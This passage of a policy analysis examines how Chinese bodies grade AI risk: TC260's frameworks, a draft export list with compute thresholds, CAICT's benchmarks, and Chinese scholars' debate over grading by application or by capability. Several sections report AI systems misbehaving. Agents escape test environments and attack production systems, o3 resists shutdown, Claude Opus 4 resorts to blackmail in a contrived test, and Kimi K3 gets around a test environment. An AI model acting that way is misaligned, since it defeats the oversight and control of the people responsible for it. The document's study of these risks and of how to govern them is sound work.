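The events before the proposal also suggest a concern with keeping technology in China. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta, but Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026. According to 荣智慧, the case played an important part in advancing the export rules. By June, officials were discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models, from light registration to keeping the most capable ones in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export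 Controls* (2026). The October draft is milder than the strictest of these options.

The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December 2026. Until the new rules take effect, a company must register before it exports a listed technology, a requirement the ministries introduced with the draft.

### Which thresholds have official force

The export list is the only one of these schemes that is binding, because of that registration requirement. It is also the clearest case of the Chinese government using computation, size and measured performance to decide how to treat a model.

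| Scheme | What is graded? | What raises the grade? | Before or after release? | What duty follows, and does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI's framework | The model | Dangerous capability, weighed with environment, attackers and society's resilience | Before release, with later reviews | Safeguards in the yellow zone, suspension in the red; voluntary |
| CAICT's tests of coding models | The model | Harmful code and failure to refuse | After release | None |
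| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | The model | A risk index for each danger | After release | None |
| Z.AI's staged release | The model | Dual-use risks, as the company judges them | Before it publishes the weights | Outside evaluation and delay; the company's own choice |
| Draft export list | The technology | Computation, size, rank, agent performance, function, data or setting | Before export; technology that is already public is exempt | Registration now, then a licence or a ban; binding on exporters |

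The duty to register arises only when technology leaves China. If the imaginary laboratory's model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the laboratory would have to register before licensing the technology to a company in Singapore, but it could keep training the model in Shanghai without telling the commerce ministry. It would make no difference in either case that the model had copied itself to another server.

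The yellow and red lines have no comparable force. Tse and colleagues cite TC260's Framework to support their recommendations on open models, but neither the Framework nor the draft grading standard appears to adopt the lines.

The laboratory and TC260 have people in common. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and the chair of TC260's AI safety working group, is a co-author of the February 2026 evaluations. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary, version 2.0 of the Framework lists leading research laboratories in its acknowledgements. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a commentary on the CAC's website that presents keeping AI under human control as the aim of governance. The committee must therefore know about the lines. Its members may think them too imprecise for a standard, or may want to deal with hospitals and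 banks first.

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark could also supply the measurements for an official threshold. In February 2026 CAICT added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, but the testing plans it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. CAICT has also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it considers the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. The draft grading standard could produce a similarly low grade if its graders let a low likelihood offset an extreme harm.

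Open-weight models may be the first to get an official capability tier. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent centre to assess these models on three levels, based on how capable they are and how far they could spread. The highest level would cover very capable models that pose a serious threat if malicious actors obtain them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests the government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) for open-weight models, which could give a scheme like this official backing.

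## How analysts outside China read the tiers

Foreign analysts mostly agree about what the Chinese documents contain, and nobody disputes that TC260's five levels are advisory. They disagree about why Chinese officials now write so much about catastrophic risk, and so about whether a tier for dangerous capabilities will follow. Some think official concern is growing and will turn into requirements. Others think political control and economic growth drive the rules that matter, and that the rest is mostly signalling. A few close observers think the Chinese government hasn't decided yet.

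AI Safety in China is written in English, but its publisher, Concordia AI, is based in Beijing, so the newsletter isn't one of these outside readings.

### Growing concern

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made the most careful case that concern is growing. They cite version 2.0's fuller treatment of catastrophic risk and the participants named in its acknowledgements, who include the technical bodies closest to government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. To them, this participation suggests that the document could be a foundation for later policy.

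The analysts treat it as an open question which of the Framework's nearly thirty risks the Communist Party puts first. Political content has driven the binding rules so far, and they expect that to continue. They call the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. They conclude only that the growing technical detail may be giving substance to safety talk that had been mostly symbolic.

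Events in 2026 have strengthened their case. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces that idea from the Framework to higher-ranking statements. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI should always remain under human control.

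A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the speech says it contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. The contributor doubts that the mention shows concern about alignment, meaning whether a model's own goals match what people want. "Loss of control" could refer to failures in several kinds of AI system.

The most hopeful outside reading comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats Chinese statements as evidence that the Chinese government might be willing to coordinate on the danger. That may be right, but a willingness to talk to the US government does not amount to a rule for Chinese laboratories.

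Some readings of version 3.0 make the change look more sudden than it was. Thorbecke (2026) writes in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* that version 3.0 "explicitly adds loss of control risks", but version 1.0 already covered them two years earlier. The warning about self-improvement, which Thorbecke discusses in an earlier column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, is new. Anyone who counts restatements as new concerns will overestimate how fast concern is rising.

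### Control and economic growth

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) is the best recent statement of the opposing view, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. In it, Channing Lee argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, focusing on the model, while the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed. "Control" here means the party's command over information, data and social order.

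Lee's account of the bureaucracy explains why this would matter for a tier. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security mainly favor control, while the state planning agency and the industry ministry mainly favor speed and are carrying out a plan for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee thinks China's frontier-risk researchers, including those at Shanghai AI Laboratory, have far less authority than either camp. A developer's most pressing worry is usually a violation involving political content, which can endanger the whole business, rather than a future capability threshold.

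Lee cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which includes fake videos of leaders that could set off unrest. Reuters, reporting on what appears to be the same essay, focused on Chen's warning that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Both accounts can be accurate, since Chen puts political content first but also fears what certain models can do. The models he names are American, however, and no Chinese grade would restrain their developers.

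Alvin Wang Graylin reports something similar from Shanghai in conference notes written with colleagues. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They paid little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons, and developers already found the existing rules burdensome. These contacts are unnamed, and several also argued that better safety required more American chips, so they had an interest in what Graylin reported.

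Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same collection, had nearly the opposite impression. He calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and describes a network of Chinese laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that now divide up the evaluation of frontier models. But his account supports Lee on the question of authority, because he finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its results automatically affect regulatory approval.

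The strongest support for the claim that frontier language is diplomacy comes from a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, drew on dozens of interviews about the association. They found that it mainly represents China abroad, and they saw few signs that it tests models at home. They think the government probably supports it mostly to take part in global discussions. They also think the association's experts are sincerely worried about catastrophe and may be influencing the leadership.

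Scott Singer co-wrote both Carnegie studies, which conflict less than they seem to. An association that represents China at summits can serve a mostly diplomatic purpose even if a standards committee writes its document mostly for a domestic audience.

One can also answer Lee without disputing the premise. Thorbecke points out that a party obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate machines that escape it. Sheehan and Singer make the same connection, writing of AI escaping human, "and therefore the party's", control. Even a regime preoccupied with censorship could therefore have a motive for a tier based on loss of control. The motive is weaker for a tier based on weapons uplift, where the model does exactly what its user asks.

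### On the agenda, without a decision

Matt Sheehan gave a more tentative account than the Carnegie article had in a May 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* He had asked people involved in version 2.0 what its new passages on safety meant. They said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

This reading is second-hand and dates from September 2025, but few other outside readings are based on asking people involved in the Framework directly. It also fits the text, which describes self-replication without assigning it a level.

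Then Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington that spring, unsettled whatever view was forming. Sheehan had heard conflicting accounts from people who deal with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some officials apparently saw Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed badly shaken.

Sheehan fits this into a sequence seen before with the internet, "control, harness, govern". Officials first secure political control over a technology, then spread it through the economy, and only afterwards deal with its wider effects. For AI, Sheehan dates the control phase from 2021 to 2023, and sees the current drive for adoption as the second phase and the rules on companion chatbots as the start of the third. Gewirtz expects the last phase to arrive abruptly for AI, saying "that other shoe has to drop". Internet companies had years of relative freedom as long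 as they censored, until regulators saw financial and social dangers and cracked down on the whole sector.

Sheehan and Gewirtz disagree about why Chinese officials have worried less than Americans about AI-assisted biological weapons. Sheehan suggests, in what he calls a half-baked idea, that China doesn't feel besieged by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz rejects this because few governments plan as intently for the worst case as China's does. He thinks officials doubt how much AI adds to what attackers can already do. If he is right, a convincing test result could change officials' minds fairly quickly. There are signs that their views have partly shifted. According to AI Safety in China, the government's arms control white paper mentions the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but no other use of AI for weapons or cyberattack.

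### The September summit

Analysts on every side could find support for their views in Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries see AI as central to economic and military competition.

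Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, had said much the same days earlier. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing and says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. Beijing could reject such a pause and still be sincerely concerned about AI, since a government can fear a technology without letting a rival decide how fast it is developed.

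The outcome went somewhat beyond what Sheehan had expected in May, when a hotline for AI incidents seemed unlikely. There has been little follow-up. Thorbecke reports that after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, China's official account included only one line on AI safety. None of the reported agreements mentions a capability threshold, and an incident channel is more like a severity level than a capability threshold because it is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

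### A domestic or a foreign audience?

Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 writes the Framework mainly for a domestic audience. They take seriously the possibility that it is mainly for foreigners, which would make its passages on catastrophe poor evidence of what Chinese laboratories will have to do. Version 2.0 presents its predecessor as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme, and both versions came with official English translations. But the committee published version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, and at the UN meetings a week later China promoted a different initiative, on international cooperation in using AI.

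Version 3.0 adds evidence for each side. TC260 again chose the cybersecurity week for the launch, this time in Jinan, a provincial capital. The document is fully bilingual and names the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, as a platform for international work. Its list of inherent risks includes a complaint that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut AI supply chains. TC260 lists this complaint beside flawed chips and faulty software, but it seems meant more for Washington than for engineers.

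The grading scheme is the most domestically focused part of China's approach. The January guide, for example, would tell a clinic to raise its safety maturity, which serves no diplomatic purpose. Sheehan and Singer are therefore probably right to take the grades seriously as a plan for Chinese regulators. This domestic focus also helps explain why the grades depend so much on setting, since the people expected to use them run hospitals and banks, and hardly any of them train frontier models.

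### How often frameworks have become standards

Sheehan and Singer's forecast rests largely on TC260's record of turning the Framework into standards. That record is short, and it varies by subject.

| What the Framework recommends | What followed by December 2026 | Present force |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content (1.0) | National standards within a year | Binding |
| Graded risks (2.0) | A call for drafters after ten days, a draft after ten months | Draft of a voluntary standard |
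| Preventing loss of control (2.0) | Guidelines on agents after eight months; a mandatory standard on agents in preparation | Guidelines issued, standard unfinished |
| Registration above a computing or reasoning threshold (1.0) | No register; a computing threshold only in the draft export list | None for domestic use |
| Keeping weapons data out of training (1.0 and 2.0) | No specific test in the security assessment for chatbots | None |

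Labelling is the clearest success, but it owes little to the Framework. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis already required labels on content that might mislead the public, so the standard spelled out an existing duty. The grading draft is better evidence of the Framework's influence, because nothing comparable for AI existed before. It came quickly, as Sheehan and Singer predicted, but fifteen months after version 2.0 it is still not binding.

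The two stalled recommendations, on registration and weapons data, are the ones most useful for a capability tier. So "frameworks become standards" is a fair generalisation about TC260's work, but a poor way to predict whether a particular sentence in a framework will make it into a standard. The drafters have moved fastest where a regulator already had the power to act or where an ordinary company could apply the resulting standard.

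### Whether an advisory grade changes conduct

Chinese laboratories became more open about frontier risk in the autumn of 2026. Only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a published safety report, according to an analysis that Thorbecke cites. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

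These are capability tests, and two of the country's largest developers arranged them even though no binding rule required them to. Thorbecke doesn't connect either decision to the five levels, and attributes the pressure to alarm abroad and, increasingly, to debate and planned legislation at home.

Sheehan suggests that such testing took so long because Chinese laboratories already had many mandatory requirements to meet. In this account, they test for what the regulator asks about and have added little beyond that, while American laboratories historically faced few rules and put their effort into voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities.

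This compliance mentality seems to be a reason to read the tiers more closely, though people who doubt the official language often treat it as a reason to dismiss them. If a laboratory does little beyond what the assessment requires, a warning in a preface would have almost no effect on it, but its behaviour could change a great deal if the standard that regulators use as a checklist included a dangerous-capability test.

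### What to expect next

Analysts who see growing concern should expect TC260 to finish the grading standard and sector regulators to write it into their own rules. A standard that tests models for weapons uplift or self-replication would be stronger evidence for their view, since regulators could restrict an agent's permissions out of ordinary worries about data leaks.

Several forecasts concern open-weight models. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), a consultancy's note on Xi's July speech, predicted that Beijing would stay committed to open source but might tighten control over new releases and the distribution of weights. The October export draft only partly fits this prediction, because it exempts published models. Kristy Loke, writing in the same collection as Graylin and Triolo, expects officials to keep exploring risk tiers and pre-release testing, and sees little incentive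 for a blanket ban.

If Lee is right about control and speed, the next binding rules will cover political content and the social effects of AI, while tests for catastrophic capabilities remain voluntary. The 2027 adoption target would make officials reluctant to delay a useful model. A rule requiring laboratories to test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, whether or not they could sway public opinion, would be strong evidence against this view.

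If Beijing is undecided, it will probably do little until something forces a decision, and then do a great deal at once. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) says the first Chinese model to match Mythos will likely force that decision, and asks whether Xi will "license, lock down, or let it rip". Washington had responded to Mythos with what amounted to a prior approval system. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model matching Mythos before the end of the year.

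A trigger adopted in those circumstances would probably concern cyberattack, the ability that made Mythos alarming. Officials could add it quickly as a new entry on the list for expert ethics review. Triggers for self-replication and biological weapons might not follow until those risks caused a similar shock.

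## The Chinese case for grading by application, and its critics

Beijing may not have decided what to do about dangerous capabilities. But some Chinese scholars give reasons to regulate uses rather than capabilities. They mostly do so while writing about terrorism, arms control or company practice, not to defend TC260's five levels, but their reasons make a serious case for those levels too.

### Danger depends on circumstances

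Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, makes the central point that governments should look at "context risk" (情境风险) as well as "capability risk" (能力风险). Qi was writing in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a Tsinghua University collection on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In Qi's example, an AI tool that helps design biological agents becomes highly dangerous only when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials can cross borders and practical know-how spreads online.

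A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 people want to grow a dangerous pathogen. One in ten can get the materials, and one in a hundred of those has the skill, so one person succeeds. If a model raises the share with the skill to one in ten, ten people succeed. If suppliers then screen orders so well that only one person in a hundred gets the materials, the number falls back to one, although the model is as capable as before.

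The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a hacker needs no materials that a supplier could withhold. It also supports inspecting laboratories and screening DNA orders more than it supports grading applications. A company that grades its homework tutor would describe the tutor's setting and task, but an official couldn't learn from that description how laboratories are supervised in the countries where the tutor's users live. Qi doesn't rule out controls on models, and suggests that China and the United States start with steps such as guardrails on chemical and biological output.

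Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, puts more weight on capability in the same collection. Xiao argues that the risk doesn't depend entirely on intentions, because the spread of capability changes what untrained people can attempt. Xiao cites a December 2025 study by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research institute, in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recreating poliovirus. Xiao acknowledges that accurate guidance doesn't prove a novice would succeed, but the finding suggests that the scarcity of expertise, one of Qi's circumstances, is disappearing.

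The best reply to the objection that a terrorist won't file a form describing an intended use is that the provider does the filing. Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes in the Tsinghua collection how someone flags a suspicious user, the platform checks, and companies and regulators deal with the case together. A better application grade could build on this by making providers assess what a hostile customer could do with the product, as well as what the intended customer will do. It would still miss a terrorist who runs a private copy of the model.

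### Harm inside the laboratory

The claim that harm arises in use is hardest to defend for an unreleased model. The CAC's own warning of 1 September 2026, carried by the news site 光明网, describes agents that escaped their test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real production systems.

A defender of application-based grading could answer that a safety test is itself a use. The tester gives the model tools, a task and perhaps a network connection, and the harm comes from what the model does with them. TC260 could include such tests in its definition of an application, so that a laboratory would have to grade any run in which a model can act on outside systems. Grading would then cover laboratory models that are now left out because they have no application.

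This repair would work fairly well for loss of control, but only if the grader assumed the worst about the model. "Safety test in an isolated environment" sounds like one of the least dangerous settings, so the grade would be useful only if it rose when the model might be able to hack its way out. The grade would then depend mostly on capability.

Zhou Hui, who led the first scholars' draft law, would start even earlier. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, and wants a law that covers design and training as well as deployment. A trained model that no one is using can't do much by itself, but a thief can steal it, and the laboratory could not use any description of the model's future applications to decide how well to guard it.

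### One model behind thousands of products

A general-purpose model's level of risk depends on how it is used. The same model might sort a library's catalogue and adjust the valves in a chemical plant, and a grade that suited the plant would be far too strict for the library. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on industry practice from the industry ministry's think tank, adds that a company that writes its safety policy around a model has trouble identifying what risks the model will bring, because the forms that AI products take are still changing.

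But the best objection comes from the same report, in which CAICT points out that companies building on someone else's model often don't know its training data or technical details. They can add filters and other guardrails, but these don't effectively prevent dangers that come from the model itself. Under application-based grading, these companies therefore have to judge dangers that they can't inspect or remove.

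Suppose 3,000 companies build chatbots on a model that can help with a biological weapon, and each has a 99% chance of noticing this. About 30 would miss it, and a terrorist needs only one of those chatbots. Testing the model once, before any company receives it, would be cheaper and safer.

A better application grade could deal with this by having the model's developer test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, which would set a minimum level for every product built on the model. A company could argue for a level below that minimum by showing that its product blocked the dangerous capabilities. The library's catalogue tool might qualify easily, since it only needs to return shelf numbers, while an open-ended chatbot would have a harder time.

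Other Chinese researchers already combine the two. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (2026), Jia Kun, Fang Binxing and colleagues trace the risks of language models to both the model's internal complexity and its interaction with the outside world. They use a standardised "risk label card" to analyse real incidents, then sort risks into high, medium and low. A developer could supply a card like this with its model to the companies that use it.

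### Thresholds that go out of date

Capability thresholds are hard to write and soon become outdated. CAICT describes abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones, and that developers cannot predict from theory or control precisely through training. A list of dangerous capabilities written this year could omit the one that matters next year. Computing thresholds also become outdated as developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power.

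A 2025 glossary from the Tsinghua centre, *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）*, finds no definition in Chinese writing of "loss of control" as it applies to AI. It distinguishes two senses from general usage. In the first, a thing stops working by the rules or as people wish; in the second, people lose their ability to operate and manage it. A threshold based on the first sense could include ordinary malfunctions, such as a faulty lift.

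Inspectors also have less to measure in AI than in arms control. They can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that comparisons with nuclear technology overlook differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the Tsinghua centre, similarly argues in the Tsinghua collection that AI is too commercial and too easy to obtain for governments to contain it with numerical limits or controls on materials.

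These scholars are writing about international security, and their point is weaker for domestic regulation. A Chinese regulator only has to ask a few known companies for their test results before release, which is much easier than verifying a treaty by finding every copy of every model in the world.

Lists of applications also go out of date. The CAC warning singles out OpenClaw, an agent with system-level access to its user's computer, which became popular at the start of 2026. A list of high-risk applications written the previous summer would probably not have included anything like it. Europe has had trouble keeping up too. Fudan University's *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the technical standards for the EU's high-risk systems, which the AI Act grades by use, were not ready on time. The difficulty of keeping up is therefore a poor reason to prefer one kind of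 grading over the other, though it does justify reviewing any scheme often.

Distrust of foreign tests is a separate problem. In its warning, the CAC accuses unnamed countries of fabricating test reports on large models to smear other countries' technology. An official who believes that will be reluctant to let a foreign benchmark decide whether a Chinese company can release its model. But Chinese institutions can run their own tests, and several already do, so this is more an objection to foreign testing than to measuring capability.

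### Sector regulators

Li Qiang makes a legal version of the case, arguing that because AI is an enabling technology, its misuse causes different harms in different fields. China therefore relies on a system of separate rules, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Biosecurity Law and regulations on critical infrastructure. A health official knows the harm a missed tumour can do and how doctors check one another's work, and a central AI office could not easily know as much about every field.

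This is convincing for hospitals and banks. It barely covers a novice who asks a general chatbot about pathogens, because several authorities would have an interest in that conversation and none would necessarily have tested the model beforehand. Li seems to accept that the field-by-field approach needs something more. Li recommends, among other measures, safety red lines for large models, with restricted deployment for those at a higher risk level. This risk level applies to the model, although Li doesn't explain how to assign it.

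### Small developers and open weights

Qi also warns that a framework built only around restriction might suppress legitimate innovation and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. Qi would strengthen institutions and technical safeguards before limiting the spread of capability in general. A 2026 report from CGAIG, Fudan's centre for global AI governance, likewise presents open-source release as a way to lower technical barriers and narrow the gap between countries.

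Open models are also useful for defence. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, to analyse a July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A rule that kept GLM-5.2 private might have slowed Hugging Face's analysis.

The argument about burdens can easily be used to support a capability threshold, though. Application-based grading requires every clinic, school and start-up with an AI product to assess it, whereas a high capability threshold would apply to perhaps a dozen laboratories, all of which can afford to run tests. The burden on small developers is therefore a reason to set the threshold high, but not much of a reason to have none.

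Application-based grading does worst with open-weight models, because after publication there may be no operator to fill in a grade. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, wants Chinese companies to keep supervising the open models they have released. The companies could fix later versions and warn users, but they could not recall copies already released.

Xiao proposes that before publishing a model, developers ask which of its capabilities the public can safely have, instead of whether the model should be open. General reasoning and help with programming could be open. Models with proven abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with advanced skill at deception, would get a restricted release. Companies would test how people without expertise might misuse the model, bring in outside specialists, and delay releasing the weights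 if safety research was not far enough along.

This is a capability trigger, and it comes from a Chinese security scholar at one of the country's leading universities. The best reply is probably that dangerous users will turn to another country's models if one country restricts its own, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage" (安全套利). That does limit what China could achieve alone, but the argument is less persuasive coming from a country whose companies publish some of the strongest open models, since users may not find an equally good substitute elsewhere.

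TC260 could try to preserve application-based grading by treating the publication of a model's weights as an application and grading it by the worst thing a stranger could plausibly do with them. The grade would then depend almost entirely on capability, because a stranger with the weights could do nearly anything the model can do.

### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

Some Chinese experts accept that a model might escape human control but think that officials have more urgent work. CAICT expressed this view in a ranking in its AI safety report, published on 24 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the ranking is based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

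| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave risks that current systems already show | High | High | Present in current systems | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control linked to AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |
| Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or threats of limited scope | Limited, or not yet physical | Not specified | Early, for proofs of concept | Low |

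According to the newsletter's English summary, "AGI-related self-awareness and loss of control risks are designated 'medium-low priority'". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. CAICT adds that these risks need long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance.

Ranking work this way is reasonable for officials with limited time. Chatbots already leak data, and a regulator focused on superintelligence could neglect the people affected. But the method can leave preparation too late. TC260's grading standard, begun in September 2025, was still a draft in December 2026. If a danger becomes likely only a year before it arrives, and the rule against it takes two years to write, officials who wait until then to start will finish a year late.

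Likelihood is also the variable CAICT knows least about. Its January 2026 report describes the difficulty of calculating the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. Officials can count past cases of data leaks, but rating the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened as "low" is a judgement, and under the ranking that judgement can outweigh the highest possible severity.

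CAICT's ranking may also need updating by its own method, which puts risks that current systems already show in the top row if their consequences are serious enough. The ranking concerns loss of control linked to AGI, but a model can break out of a test without being anywhere near AGI. The January report already cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a contrived scenario. Models then broke out of tests in 2026. The Straits Times reports that one of them, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a British test environment in August.

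The ranking omits biological and nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China calls the omission surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. The ranking is therefore no reason to postpone a trigger for weapons uplift.

### Weng Chunlu's safety baseline

In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu asks how to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He proposes designing for the worst case and treating extreme scenarios as certain to occur, however unlikely they are. Weng is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, and his article doesn't represent the school's position.

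He defines a safety threshold as the point in an AI system's development just before its risks exceed people's ability to control them. He rejects a fixed threshold because he thinks it will either hold the technology back or stop protecting people when conditions change. He would adjust the threshold continually, using data from inside the system, from its surroundings and from past incidents. Developers would have to explain each change to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level.

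This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds go out of date. Its main weakness is that nobody can observe the point at which people are about to lose control. A regulator would need an earlier sign, such as a model's success at disabling its own monitoring, and Weng doesn't specify one.

His other proposals are more concrete:

- Critical systems would have a physical cut-off, independent of the software, that works like a circuit breaker.
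- A list would match levels of capability with levels of risk. Models that can write code autonomously would be in the high-danger class and undergo an audit every month.
- Robots that can act physically would require a deposit in proportion to the most damage they could do.
- If one region detected an extreme risk, authorities could freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide until they had checked them.
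- Development teams would be responsible for life for the extreme risks their systems cause.

The list of capabilities is a true capability trigger, but its one software example shows how hard it is to decide which models should qualify. Many ordinary chatbots can now write working programs. If all of the more than 700 generative models registered by the end of 2025 qualified, auditors would have to do at least 8,400 audits a year, mostly of models that pose no unusual danger. A narrower entry for models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would be more useful.

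Weng and Xiao also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. Xiao would generally allow the open release of models that help with programming, while Weng puts autonomous coding in the high-danger class. Cyberattacks since they wrote have made Weng's worry look better founded. Still, the two would treat the same coding model in opposite ways even though both want to regulate capability, which gives some support to officials who say the categories aren't ready.

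### Fudan's doubts about every kind of tier

Yang and colleagues at Fudan criticise both application-based and capability-based grading. They call application-based grading the most workable approach for policy and a necessary starting point. But it assumes that people can identify and sort risks in advance, and the researchers doubt that this holds for systems whose behaviour changes with the situation and can surprise their makers. Capability-based grading is weak because the boundaries between levels are blurred and danger may jump suddenly instead of rising step by step.

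Yang and colleagues think that tiers fail altogether for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their philosophical argument is that existing frameworks treat AI as a tool with a list of possible faults, whereas a superintelligent system would change how people live, think and relate to one another. Borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, they call this a "spherical" risk (球状风险), one that forms inside the shared space between people and machines.

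They illustrate it with the case of Jonathan Gavalas, an American who died by suicide in 2025 after becoming attached to Google's Gemini chatbot, and whose father has sued the company. They say the danger grew out of the relationship over about two months. Neither a form listing Gemini's setting and task nor a test of whether Gemini could make weapons would have revealed much about it.

They propose replacing the tiers with a kind of contract between people and AI systems. Software would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend the matter when one arose and leave people to discuss and decide it, with help from an "ethicist AI". Their criticism of the tiers is more valuable than this proposal, because a regulator would struggle to turn the proposal into a rule and it is unclear why a system far cleverer than people would keep to the contract.

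Other Chinese experts would prefer a power to stop dangerous projects. AI Safety in China summarises a November 2025 report by a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. In the report, around 40 Chinese and foreign contributors, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, proposed international emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt the deployment of models. The official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so the proposal seems to have come more from experts than politicians.

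Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that models with their safeguards removed could make biological terrorism easier. In a later Tsinghua essay, Xiao Qian calls for China and the United States to discuss safety testing together. Concern in China about dangerous capabilities therefore extends beyond computer scientists and beyond a single institution.

### The warnings of September 2026

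Wang Lihong, deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, made the agency's 1 September statement at a press conference for National Cybersecurity Week. Wang listed five kinds of risk: technical weaknesses that are hard to remove, leaps in model capability, fast-changing applications, misuse, and foreign "technological hegemony". Naming leaps in capability as a risk is the closest an official has come to the critics' position. According to the 光明网 report, some frontier models have become much better at finding software flaws, which makes attacks easier and overturns defences based on fixed rules and patches. Wang said the extreme risk of loss of control requires "high vigilance" (高度警惕).

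Wang treated biology differently. In one sentence under misuse, between polluted online content and lost jobs, Wang warned that AI has lowered the barrier to entry in biology, genetics and other fields with high ethical risks. The harm Wang named is a breach of research ethics. That could include someone making a pathogen, but the sentence places the danger among scientists and doesn't mention terrorists or weapons.

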